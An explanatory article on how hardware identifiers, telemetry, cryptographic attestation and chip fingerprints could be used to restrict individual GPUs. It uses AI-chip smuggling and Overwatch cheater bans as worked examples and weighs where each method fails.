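# Hardware identifiers and telemetry as a way to restrict individual graphics processors: how it works and where it fails

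## What does it take to restrict a single device?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, and games still use them for that. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic, mostly multiplying big grids of numbers, so data centres now buy GPUs by the thousand to train and run those models. Some GPUs are built into the same chip as a laptop's main processor. Others come on a graphics card, a separate board that plugs into a PC, or on the heavier boards of a data-centre server. People often say "GPU" when they mean the whole card.

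Three companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, design nearly all the graphics cards for PCs. Nvidia had 90% of desktop cards in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) put third-quarter shipments at 11.2 million cards, with Nvidia's share down 0.7 points. Most of these chips change hands several times. Nvidia supplies board makers and server makers, which supply distributors, shops and cloud companies, and a few years later the card is sold second-hand.

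Restricting a single device means stopping one card while leaving millions of others alone. Online games have done something like this to PCs for years with hardware bans, which refuse service to a machine or component whatever account someone uses on it. Several groups have made the idea attractive for graphics cards too. Cheaters come back to a game under a new name an hour after losing the old one. During the card shortage of 2020 and 2021, resellers bought up stock to sell at a markup and cryptocurrency miners bought cards in bulk, while gamers went without. Smugglers move AI chips into China despite US export controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

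Restricting a whole product line would affect everyone who owns the product, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Nvidia lists MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines among the uses of its GPUs, as well as gaming PCs. Smuggling makes the problem harder because a chip that is legal in a Malaysian data centre is contraband in Shanghai, and an inspector can't tell from the model name whether a chip has been smuggled.

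### The four steps

To restrict a single device, somebody has to recognise it, learn something about its use or its owner, decide whether to restrict it, and then enforce the decision. Mobile phones are a good first example because phone networks already do all four on a large scale.

Recognising a device requires a hardware identifier, a value tied to a physical component, such as a serial number or a key stored in the chip. A phone's identifier is its IMEI. The rules of GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, require manufacturers to embed this number when they make the phone, so that nobody can change it later, though some phones may not comply. BGR's *What Does Your Smartphone's IMEI Number Actually Mean?* gives the example 35024715 120807 4, in which the first eight digits give the make and model, the next six are the individual phone's serial number, and the last is a check digit. Six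 digits allow a million serial numbers. A network can therefore cut off a single phone by matching the full number, but refusing every number that starts with 35024715 could cut off up to a million phones.

Identifying a device is of little use without a reason to restrict it. With phones, the reason usually comes from outside the device, when an owner reports a theft. With computers, it often comes from telemetry, the data that software on a device automatically sends to a vendor or operator about the device's state and use. Nvidia described its version as a software agent that customers install to monitor the health, integrity and inventory of their GPUs, in a statement carried by TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

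GPUs already collect a lot of data that such an agent could report. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has counters for calculations, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power consumption, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses adapting them to police how people use AI chips. It rates this as the cheapest way to meter a chip and the weakest against a hostile owner. Engineers built the counters for debugging, and the counters can be accessed through the firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. The paper's assessment seems right, and the worry applies to telemetry generally, because the person who has the machine also has the most reason to falsify the readings.

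The decision to restrict a device usually takes the form of a list. A denylist is a list of devices to refuse. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it a blocklist and defines it as a documented list of specific elements that a policy blocks. An allowlist is a list of the only devices to accept. NIST's entry for the older term, *whitelist*, describes entities that an organisation knows to be benign and has approved for use. TechTarget's *Allowlisting vs blocklisting* explains that an unlisted device is accepted under a denylist but refused under an allowlist. A device with an altered or unreadable identifier also counts as unlisted, so it will tend to get past a denylist and fail an allowlist.

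Allowlists are perhaps the better choice for a data centre that knows every chip it has bought. A game publisher can hardly use one, because it wants to sell to new customers, who arrive every day on PCs it has never seen.

The last requirement is an enforcement point, the place where a restriction takes effect. It could be a game server, a driver (the software through which a computer controls its graphics card), the card's firmware or the chip itself. NIST's *policy enforcement point* entry distinguishes this from the "policy decision point", where a person or system makes the decision. Phone blocking splits the work this way. Under GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026), authorised contributors flag a phone, usually because it has been reported lost or stolen, but sometimes because it is faulty. GSMA keeps the resulting block list. A mobile operator then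 identifies the phone before letting it onto the network and refuses it access if necessary, though the operator may have had no part in the decision to flag it.

A scheme may do only some of these jobs. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets data-centre customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs, covers recognising and learning, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company had disclosed no specific enforcement procedures or penalties. Similarly, the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way of knowing where advanced chips are, but Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that it would give nobody the means to disable a diverted chip. Knowing a chip's location can still help prosecutors a great deal, but enforcement then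 depends on courts or customs, and the chip keeps working in the meantime.

### Account, person, device, model

The word "banned" covers at least four different things, and a lot of confusion about hardware bans comes from mixing them up.

A company can easily ban an account, which is just a record on its server, but the user can easily replace it if new accounts are free. Microsoft's *Learn why your account was banned or suspended from Xbox Live* describes account suspension as the ordinary penalty and device bans as a measure for "extreme circumstances". Account penalties may well be enough for most people. Xbox (2023) reported that fewer than 1% of players received a temporary suspension in 2022, and that only a third of those received a second. The company interprets this as players learning to behave, and some probably did, but players who left the service or came back under another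 account might look the same in those figures.

A no-sale list names a customer, so it has no effect on GPUs the customer already owns, and it works only as long as the customer keeps its name. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, on such a list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them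 on to China. The shell company then disappears, and its entry on a no-sale list no longer restricts anyone.

A device is one physical object that, at least in principle, keeps its identifier when its owner changes accounts, names or countries. It also keeps the identifier when the owner sells it, so a device ban can restrict a buyer the vendor has no complaint against.

Export controls mostly apply to whole models, meaning every device of one type, with rules on which chips a company may ship where. The limiter that Nvidia introduced in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining on certain gaming cards also applied to every card of the chosen type, whoever bought it.

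Restricting a device is different from restricting an account or a person. If a cheater makes a second account on the same PC, a device ban still blocks them, but an account ban doesn't. If the cheater uses a friend's PC, the ban on their own PC has no effect, and banning the friend's PC stops the friend from playing on it. AI chips present a similar problem. Mollman writes that US lawmakers worry Chinese companies could access restricted computing power remotely. A chip can be at its documented location, in its lawful owner's possession, while someone the rules were meant to exclude runs jobs on it over the internet. Detecting this requires a check on the customer, because checks on the device's identity or location would miss it.

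### Buying and using

Restrictions also differ in when they apply. A restriction on buying applies once, at the sale, and the seller enforces it. It is cheap and simple because it requires nothing from the hardware. A restriction on use has to stay in force for as long as the device works, wherever it ends up. GSMA's block list covers both, since it marks phones that others should block "from sale and / or use".

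Relying on checks at the point of sale is a problem for graphics cards and AI chips because they can be resold several times afterward. Huang told the senators that the diversion happened "somewhere down the road", with "our customers' customers' customer". As Nvidia's chief executive, he has an interest in believing this, but at least one case fits his account. Servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A check when Gigabyte sold the servers would have shown a Malaysian buyer. Catching any later transfer would have required tracking the servers or having some control over them while they ran.

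Grunewald described shipments ranging from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at once. A vendor might notice 10,000 data-centre chips going missing, if it looks. A handful in somebody's luggage would be harder to notice, so a restriction on use would help most there, if anyone could make it work.

### A banned PC and a banned card

The first example is a gaming PC whose owner plays an online shooter with anti-cheat software. The software reads identifiers from several of the PC's components and sends them to the publisher (recognise). It also checks for programs that tamper with the game, and reports one to the publisher (learn). The publisher reviews the report and adds the PC's identifiers to a denylist (decide). When the owner makes a new account and tries to log in, the game sends the identifiers again, and the publisher's server finds them on the list and refuses the connection (enforce).

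The PC still works. The publisher has not altered it and does not need to, because the owner wants to play against other people, which is possible only through the publisher's server. The server can therefore check the machine each time the owner connects. If the software reports no identifiers, the server can refuse the login for that reason alone. The owner may try to make the machine report false identifiers, which is a real weakness, but the publisher still controls access to the server.

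Suppose Nvidia wants to disable only the graphics card from that PC. The driver can recognise the card by reading its identifiers, but the driver runs on the owner's computer. Nvidia learns the identifiers only if they are sent back through telemetry, which the owner may never have switched on. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says the company's monitoring and diagnostic software operates with the user's knowledge and consent. Only the decision to block the card is as easy as before, since it takes one more line in a database.

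There is no obvious place to enforce Nvidia's denylist. When a program draws a picture or multiplies two grids of numbers, the main processor sends the data to the card through a slot on the motherboard, and the card does the work and returns the result the same way. All of this happens inside the case. The card does not log in anywhere, so it works just as well in a PC with no internet connection. Adding its number to the denylist would not change how it runs.

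To go further, Nvidia would have to enforce the restriction on the machine itself. A new driver or firmware update could include the list, or the designers could have built a mechanism into the chip before it was sold. The owner would have to install the driver or firmware, and would have good reason to refuse if they suspected what it contained. Nvidia has some leverage because new games often need new drivers, but it probably has less over owners of AI servers that run the same software for months.

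The third option conflicts with Nvidia's position that its GPUs do not and should not have a kill switch. Nvidia wrote that while arguing against proposed rules, so it isn't a neutral source. Still, the relevant point is easy to check against ordinary experience, since people run these cards offline all the time.

Game consoles fall somewhere in between. Most Xbox penalties restrict only the online service, so suspended accounts can usually still play single-player games. But Xbox limits its penalties by choice. For the most serious violations, it reserves the power to suspend everything an account can do, including access to games the player has paid for. Nvidia says it has kept no comparable power over its graphics cards.

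A denylist has to reach a card before it can do anything, so a card that receives nothing from its maker keeps working. An allowlist would avoid this problem by requiring each card to have current permission to run, so a card cut off from its maker would stop. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to propose something similar next year, Infobae reported. Advanced processors would need a licence to operate, and each would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would put the enforcement point much closer to the chip, but every lawful owner would depend on the licence arriving on time.

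## How can one graphics card be told apart from another of the same model?

Each entry in a denylist or allowlist must match exactly one card. Two cards of the same model look alike, run the same driver and perform almost identically. To tell them apart, someone has to give each card a unique number or secret key, or find small, accidental manufacturing differences.

These approaches differ mainly in how easily someone else can copy the identifier. Anyone who can read a number can repeat it, so a number alone identifies a card only if everyone who passes it along is honest.

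### The label and the model code

The simplest identifier is the serial number, printed on a sticker on the card. Nvidia (2023) tells owners to look for the sticker, which also has a bar code, near the bracket that holds the card in the case. Anyone holding the card can read the sticker or replace it using a label printer. Smugglers already relabel chips, so a customs officer who finds that the sticker matches a shipping document has little evidence that the card is the one listed.

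Software can usually check the serial number printed on a data-centre or workstation card. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, a command-line tool for monitoring GPUs, lists an electronic serial number that matches the printed one and describes it as unique and unchangeable. Data-centre staff can often read this number remotely through the server's management controller, a small separate computer used to administer the machine. Nvidia gives directions for Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers, but warns that some controllers can't list the number. An inspector who can power up the card and trust the machine it is in can therefore detect a swapped sticker.

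The serial number belongs to the board, though, and several GPUs on one board may share it. Some cards may not have a readable serial number. Nvidia's *Device Queries*, the reference for the software library beneath nvidia-smi, lists serial numbers as available only for products with an infoROM, a small store of settings and other data on the board. In a forum thread, *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, one user reported that GeForce cards, Nvidia's gaming range, always showed "N/A" in the output other people had posted. The user also pointed out that several companies build GeForce cards and would have to coordinate their numbering. One person's search is weak evidence, but the nvidia-smi manual also says that very limited information is available for most GeForce cards. A denylist of serial numbers would probably miss many gamers' cards.

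Every card also returns a model code, the PCI device ID, which helps the operating system find the right driver. Nvidia's driver documentation has a table matching these codes to product names. Exxact's *Basic commands to check and identify NVIDIA devices* shows a machine with two Nvidia cards that both return the code 2204. Their listings differ only in the address, 01:00.0 for one and 21:00.0 for the other, which describes the slot. If the owner swapped the two cards, the listing would look the same.

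Two further codes identify the board's vendor and that vendor's version of the board. Exxact lists the full set for a Quadro RTX 8000 as 1E30 1028 129E, where the last two codes are the additional ones. Every board of that version has the same codes, so they are like the first eight digits of a phone's IMEI without the serial number. Any program can read the model code, but an owner who controls the operating system can alter what the program receives, and even an unaltered code proves only which model the card is.

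### The number the driver reads out

The UUID (universally unique identifier), a long string of digits and letters that the driver can read from the GPU, is a better identifier for most purposes. Nvidia provides one for all its products, including gaming cards, and describes it as fixed. It isn't on any label, and each GPU has its own, even when two are on the same board. The nvidia-smi manual also lists a 64-bit "Per Device Identifier", which allows about 18 quintillion values, more than Nvidia will need.

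Reading a UUID is easy. The manual requires administrator rights for many changes to a card's settings but mentions no such requirement for listing UUIDs, so an anti-cheat program or a telemetry agent could collect them quickly. The owners of some data-centre GPUs can split a chip into several smaller virtual ones, each with its own UUID. Anyone keeping a list of UUIDs therefore has to record whether each entry refers to a whole chip or a slice.

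Nvidia calls the UUID "immutable", and there is no reason to doubt that the number stays the same inside the card. But a game publisher's server can't read the card directly. The driver gets the number from the card and passes it to the library, which passes it to a program on the PC, which sends it to the server over the internet. The owner controls nearly all of that path. Spoofing, which means making a device report an identifier that isn't its own, only requires changing the number somewhere along the way.

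The server can't tell a copied UUID from the original, because the two are identical. This is a serious problem when the person running the software wants one card to pass for another, but it matters little to a data-centre operator counting its own cards, which has no reason to fake their UUIDs.

### A secret inside the chip

Cryptography can identify a card without relying on a number that anyone can repeat. The card signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In practice, nobody can work out the private key from the public one, so the card can show that it holds a particular private key without revealing it.

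Nvidia puts such a key in its recent data-centre GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) says the manufacturer burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses, tiny components that hold their setting permanently, while making the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can access the key. Nvidia states that its Blackwell GPUs never expose the private key to software, firmware or the host computer.

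Each private key comes with a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Certificates are meant to be shared, and Nvidia supplies the ones needed for these checks through a public web service. An impostor who copies a certificate still can't sign anything without the private key. An attacker with the chip in a well-equipped laboratory might extract that key, but this is far harder than changing a line of text on its way to a server.

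The design inside the GPU is proprietary, so Gu and colleagues pieced together parts of this account from patents, a conference talk and the open parts of Nvidia's driver. They found that Nvidia's own descriptions are inconsistent about which internal processor performs the signing. The inconsistency seems harmless, since both processors are in the part of the chip that users already have to trust, but outsiders are still relying on Nvidia's word for much of this.

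### Attestation step by step

In attestation, the GPU uses its key to sign a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and a program called the verifier checks the statement. A cloud company could use attestation to check a GPU in one of its servers.

The verifier first generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the GPU must include in its signed reply. Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could record one valid reply and replay it for years after selling the chip. Intel's Trust Authority service, which can check Nvidia GPUs, uses a 32-byte nonce, long enough that the same value will essentially never come up twice (Intel, 2026).

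The reply is a report with 64 measurements of things like the firmware and the configuration. Each measurement is a hash, a short code calculated from longer data so that almost any change to the data changes the code. The report also gives the driver and firmware versions. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware.

A valid signature shows only that somebody holds the key, so the verifier must also establish whose key it is. According to Gu and colleagues, it does this before requesting the report, using a chain of five certificates. The attestation certificate covers the key that signs the report, and the Device Identity Key signs that certificate. An Nvidia authority signs the device identity certificate, and the chain continues up through a certificate for the model to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier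 uses its own stored copy of the root because it gets part of the chain from the driver, and a tampered driver could supply a fake root and matching fake certificates.

The verifier also checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates has been revoked. In Intel's sample output, the certificate for the GPU's report expires on 31 December 9999, so revocation seems to be the only practical way to retire a GPU's identity. Nvidia could in principle use revocation as a denylist for individual chips, but it would work only where somebody runs the check.

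The verifier then downloads Nvidia's reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report, checks that the files' signatures are valid, and compares each measurement with the allowed values. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails. Intel's output gives a single true-or-false result for up to eight GPUs, followed by details for each one.

Passing attestation shows only that a genuine Nvidia GPU in an approved state has just responded, and any other such GPU would pass too. To restrict one particular card, the verifier also has to check the identity in the report. In Intel's sample, this is a 48-digit number for each device. It serves the same purpose as a UUID, but it comes with a signature that another card can't produce.

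A card can fail the check even if nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia's repair procedure for certain Hopper GPUs permanently switches off faulty memory channels so that the GPU can stay in service. The repair changes the measurements, and with some driver versions a repaired GPU could fail attestation. Nvidia states in its advisory that these failures are not a security problem. But a system that automatically blocked every GPU that failed would have blocked these too, even though their owners had only run Nvidia's own diagnostics.

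Sometimes a check returns no result. Intel warns that its service returns an error if Nvidia's verification service is down, and that a nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel recommends trying again. Anyone using these checks to restrict GPUs would have to decide how long a GPU may keep working without a result. A long limit helps anyone who unplugs the network cable to avoid the check, while a short one could stop customers' GPUs from working during an outage at Nvidia.

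### Which cards support it

Nvidia introduced attestation to its GPUs as part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect data from the server's owner while the GPU processes it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, date its introduction to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The Blackwell generation also supports it, and according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process for a single GPU is identical on both. Full confidential computing also requires an Intel or AMD main processor with matching features.

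Some services don't offer attestation for every chip that supports it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs integrity checks daily or on demand and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia offers the tool for Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of Hopper chips can still run attestation through other software, such as Intel's.

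Vendor attestation is often unavailable on older data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, note that many rented GPUs give their users no access to it, especially the consumer and workstation cards on commodity marketplaces. So the best identifier exists on many of the chips that export controls target, but a publisher trying to ban a cheater's GeForce card has to rely on a number that the cheater's own PC reports.

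### Fingerprints from manufacturing differences

A hardware fingerprint, which is a pattern measured from a chip's small manufacturing differences, might help identify a card that has no key or whose key may have been stolen. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and some of the differences affect timing by amounts that software can detect. Several groups have used these timing differences to recognise GPUs, and DrawnApart, a 2022 technique, does so remotely.

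Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, wanted to replace keys in schemes that check a chip's location. Their method makes a GPU's streaming multiprocessors race each other. These are similar processing blocks, and an H200 has 132 of them. In each round, one thread (a single stream of instructions) in each block reads a shared counter and adds one to it. Only one thread can do this at a time, so the number each thread reads depends on when it reaches the counter.

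If a GPU had only three blocks, A, B and C, and a counter starting at zero, A might reach the counter first and read 0, then C would read 1 and B would read 2. On another card of the same model, B might usually reach the counter before C because of a tiny difference in the silicon. The program repeats this over many rounds, and the complete list of numbers is the fingerprint. Hohentanner and colleagues published the basic idea in 2025, and Tee and Happel later added a warm-up, periodic synchronisation and other changes to get a cleaner signal.

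The researchers tested the method on 24 H200 GPUs rented from a cloud marketplace. Each GPU ran the function ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they registered the fingerprints from eight runs and held back the other two to simulate a later check. They compared each held-back fingerprint with every registered one for the same seed by adding up the differences between the two lists. The closest match came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%.

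Most errors came from the occasional run that looked unusual even for its own GPU. Tee and Happel therefore used two runs per check and kept the better match. Accuracy rose to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

The seed is a number that sets which thread races in each block and how long it waits before starting. Without it, every run on a given GPU would produce roughly the same fingerprint. An owner could save the result of the first check, ship the GPU abroad, and have any computer send the saved result whenever the vendor asked. With a seed, the vendor can ask for a different fingerprint each time, just as a nonce is used in attestation. In a separate test on 8 GPUs with 16 seeds, Tee and Happel found that different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

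Checking a fingerprint takes more preparation than checking a signature on a nonce, because the verifier can't invent a new seed for each check and must use one that somebody ran on that GPU before the sale. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds, each seed takes about 23 seconds to register. A stock of 1,000 seeds would take around six and a half hours per GPU, and would last less than three years with one check a day. The vendor would also have to keep the list secret, since an owner who learned it could run all the seeds in advance. That may be practical for a chip that costs as much as a car, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing it for gaming cards.

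### Two cards with different maps

Another kind of fingerprint comes from distances within the chip. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how long each of the 142 processing blocks on an L40, a data-centre card, takes to fetch data from the chip's large shared cache. The time ranged from about 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on which block requested the data and which part of the cache supplied it, though people usually treat it as one number for the whole card.

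They then measured a second L40. The two cards' average delays, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, were too close to tell the cards apart. Their maps of delay by block were much less alike, with a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no linear relationship. Some resemblance is expected because both chips have the same layout. With the difference in averages removed, the typical gap between matching blocks was about 12 cycles, while the measurement noise was less than a hundredth of a cycle. A classifier separated the two cards 100% of the time.

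With only two cards, however, random guessing would be right half the time. The cause of the difference also matters. Alpay and Başaran think it is probably a mixture of manufacturing variation and disabled blocks. Each L40 uses 142 of its chip's 144 blocks, and the two disabled blocks may differ from card to card. There are at most 10,296 possible pairs. If the difference came mainly from which blocks were disabled, then among 100,000 cards about ten would share each pair on average, even if the pairs were spread evenly. A test of two cards can't show how much of the difference would remain between cards with the same blocks disabled.

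The maps seem stable, at least over hours. After an hour at full load, the L40's map still matched its idle map almost perfectly. Alpay and Alpay ran a similar test on an RTX 5090, a gaming card, for six hours at full load, and the correlation with the first map never fell below 0.999. They also distinguished that card from an RTX PRO 6000 with complete accuracy. But those are different products, with 170 and 188 blocks, so, as they acknowledge, the result doesn't show whether cards of the same model can be told apart. They describe vendor attestation as the stronger method wherever a card offers it.

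Finer details are less reliable. Alpay and Başaran trained a classifier to identify which block of a card had produced a set of readings. When they trained it on an idle L40 and tested it on the same card under load, its accuracy was only 8.5%. Training it on readings under load raised accuracy to 91.4%. This task differs from telling cards apart, but fingerprint designers should probably worry about the same problem, because the vendor will register the card in a factory and check it while a customer is using it.

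### From 24 cards to 100,000

Tee and Happel's 100% accuracy is a good result for a first attempt, but a test on 24 cards can't rule out rare errors. The lower end of the interval is 98.5%, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a system checking 100,000 cards would make about 1,500 errors.

Small tests may overstate how reliably cards can be told apart. Running the same card ten times reveals very little about untested cards. The task also gets harder as the register grows, because every extra card is another chance for a false match. Suppose, for illustration, that each wrong card independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being a closer match than the right one. With 23 wrong cards, the system would make a mistake about 0.002% of the time, and a test of 480 runs would almost certainly find no mistakes. With 99,999 wrong cards, the error rate would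 be about 9.5%.

Often the system only needs to confirm a claimed identity, which is much easier than picking one card out of the whole register, as assumed so far. A phone's fingerprint reader works this way, comparing a finger only with the owner's stored prints. If a GPU is presented as number 48,213, the verifier needs to compare it only with the record for that number. At the same invented rate, a wrong card would pass about once in a million attempts, however many other cards there were.

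A check that confirms a card's identity can wrongly reject the right card. The vendor has to choose how close a match must be, and a stricter limit rejects more genuine cards. If one genuine check in a thousand failed, daily checks on 100,000 GPUs would produce 100 false alarms a day. Repeating the check would clear most of them if the failures were random, but not if some GPUs' fingerprints had drifted from the stored records. Tee and Happel measured how often their method picked the right card and plotted the distances between fingerprints, but they didn't report how often a fixed limit would accept wrong cards or reject right ones. To check known GPUs, a vendor would need those error rates more than the 98.8% figure.

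The owner of a banned card won't volunteer its identity, so a denylist that relied on fingerprints would have to compare every card that connects with every card on the list. With 10,000 banned cards and a one-in-a-million chance of a false match for each comparison, about 1% of innocent cards would match something on the list, or about 10,000 players in a game with a million. With an allowlist, the owner wants the card to be recognised and can supply its identity, so the verifier makes only one comparison. Fingerprints therefore look much more promising for tracking registered data-centre GPUs than for keeping cheaters out of a game.

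### Age, heat and imitation

Nobody has yet shown that these fingerprints last as long as the cards do. Tee and Happel say the fingerprints still need to be tested over the GPU's lifetime, after transport, after the power is switched off and on, and across a range of temperatures. The stability runs on the L40 and the RTX 5090 provide a little evidence, but they lasted only hours, at 62 to 64°C, and data-centre GPUs work for years. Transistors slow down slightly as they wear. If that changed the order of finish in the races, an honest owner's GPU could gradually stop matching its own record. The vendor might be able to correct for this, or register each GPU under several conditions, which would make registration take several times as long.

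Imitation is probably the harder problem. A fingerprint is secure only if nobody can calculate the right answer in time without having the GPU. An adversary might model one GPU well enough to predict its response to a new seed. Or they might make the function run faster than the vendor expected and use the time saved to hide the delay from a GPU that is now further away. Tee and Happel tested neither attack, and they think that finding out whether the system is secure would take repeated attempts to break it, preferably with inside knowledge of how the GPUs work.

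The function was developed by trial and error because Nvidia doesn't publish enough about the chips to design one from first principles. Nobody can say exactly what an imitator would have to reproduce, so it is hard to argue that imitation is impossible. The security of digital signatures is better established because cryptographers have spent decades trying to forge them.

Tee and Happel propose developing many different fingerprinting functions and keeping some in reserve, so that an adversary who had broken all the known ones could still fail the next check. This might well deter people, but the vendor has to measure each GPU before selling it, so the reserve functions would have to exist by then. A function invented in 2028 would have no earlier measurement to compare against for a GPU sold in 2026, unless the vendor could measure that GPU again and confirm its identity by some other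 means.

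## Why does a hardware ban cost a cheater more than an account ban?

A cheater may be able to evade a hardware ban when their own PC reports the identifier, but the ban can still be useful if coming back costs more than another few weeks of cheating are worth.

To return after a hardware ban, a cheater needs a new account and a machine that the publisher's server doesn't match to the banned one. A new component could cost hundreds of dollars, but borrowing a friend's PC could cost almost nothing.

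Overwatch, a team shooter that Blizzard released in 2016, is a useful example because the price of a new account has changed greatly. Blizzard first sold the game, though customers of Korean internet cafés could play without buying it. The 2022 sequel was free to everyone.

### Buying the game again

Before Overwatch launched in 2016, Blizzard announced that it would permanently ban anyone it caught cheating, according to GameSpot's *Overwatch Cheaters Will Receive Permanent Bans, Blizzard Confirms*. PC Gamer's *Overwatch cheaters are having a hard time* reported that Blizzard soon banned 1,572 players in China and published their names.

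PC Gamer also quoted a player on a cheat forum whom Blizzard had banned four times. The first ban came a day after the game's official release. The player bought a second copy, which lasted two days, and a third, which lasted about one, and claimed not to have cheated with either. Before trying a fourth, they changed several of the PC's identifiers and used a VPN to hide its internet address, but Blizzard banned them again. At an assumed $40 each, the four copies would have cost $160 for a few days of play.

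Blizzard may well have recognised the PC by an identifier the player had missed, but it might also have matched payment details or found cheating software still on the machine. MCV's *Blizzard being ruthless with its Overwatch cheating bans* mentions that the player admitted using a cheat during the beta test. The only source for the story is the player's own post, and they may have kept cheating and lied about it.

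### Paying by the hour

Customers of South Korea's internet cafés, or PC bangs, pay by the hour and didn't need to own Overwatch to play it there. Lewis, writing for the gaming site Twinfinite, explained that a ban normally applied to the account, so buying another copy for the same account didn't lift it. But a banned player in a café could make another free account and keep playing for a small hourly fee.

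*Blizzard changing the way Overwatch is played in PC bangs* (Carpenter, 2017) reports that Blizzard banned more than 23,000 Overwatch accounts in the first two months of 2017. Many of the cheaters used North American or European accounts, because creating a Korean account required a Korean social security number.

A hardware ban would have been a poor answer to this because the PC belonged to the café. The cheater could have moved to the next seat, leaving the owner with a machine that couldn't run one of the country's popular games. Blizzard changed the account rules instead. From 17 February 2017, anyone playing in a café needed either a Korean account or their own copy of the game.

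A banned café player therefore needed either a $40 game (at the same assumed price) or somebody else's social security number. Both articles came out before the change, so neither shows whether it worked. Korea still had cheaters in January 2025, when Blizzard's *Defense Matrix* update listed it with Japan and North America among the regions where cheaters were disrupting the games of top players and content creators.

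### Free, with a phone number

Overwatch 2 launched on 4 October 2022 as a free game, so a banned player would have been able to make a new account for free if Blizzard hadn't required a phone number. According to Blizzard's *Defense Matrix activated! Fortifying gameplay integrity and positivity in Overwatch 2*, every player needed a number, two accounts couldn't share one, and a number could create only one new account. Blizzard refused prepaid and internet phone numbers, presumably because people can get those cheaply and in quantity.

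Blizzard soon relaxed the rule. On 5 October, it announced that it would drop the requirement for most existing players, including everyone who had played since 9 June 2021, and that it expected the change to take effect on 7 October. On 17 November, it began accepting prepaid phones. Blizzard described this as a way to welcome more players, which is fair because many honest people have prepaid phones, but it also lowered the price of returning after a ban to roughly that of a prepaid SIM card.

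New players also had to win 50 ordinary matches before they could enter Competitive mode. Someone who wins half their games would need about 100 matches, or nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. Blizzard presented the requirement mainly as a gentle introduction for beginners, but added that it discourages cheaters and gives the company time to spot suspicious accounts. A cheater might finish faster by cheating in those matches too, but would risk losing the account before reaching Competitive mode.

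### Does Blizzard ban hardware?

Blizzard's public statements on cheating are about accounts. In 2016, it announced action against "accounts worldwide", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Blizzard breaks out the banhammer for thousands of Overwatch cheaters*. When Overwatch was about five years old, Blizzard said in a forum post that it detected cheaters by combining players' behaviour, reports from other players, machine-learning models and its Warden anti-cheat software, and that it banned about 1,000 accounts a week between larger waves. The post doesn't mention hardware bans, and neither do the company's 2022 and 2025 updates on cheating.

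This silence is weak evidence, because Blizzard also said it withholds details to avoid helping cheat developers. Its licence agreement is a little broader than its announcements. People whom Blizzard has specifically prohibited from using its platform may not open an account (Blizzard, 2024). That rule applies to the person, but Blizzard can enforce it only if it recognises them when they return.

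Blizzard collects some data about hardware. Windows Central's *I hope Call of Duty's anti-cheat team is paying attention* describes months of monitoring for devices that make a console treat a mouse and keyboard as a controller. Finding such a device gives Blizzard a reason to ban its user, but doesn't show that Blizzard would block the same console if somebody else signed in.

Players disagree about whether Blizzard bans hardware. The forum thread *Why does Blizzard not hardware ID ban?* starts from the assumption that Blizzard bans only accounts. One player replies that hardware bans are usually for very serious cases, and another guesses that Blizzard avoids them because Windows might give it spoofed information. None of them cites Blizzard. The company quite possibly bans some hardware, but nobody outside it can say how often.

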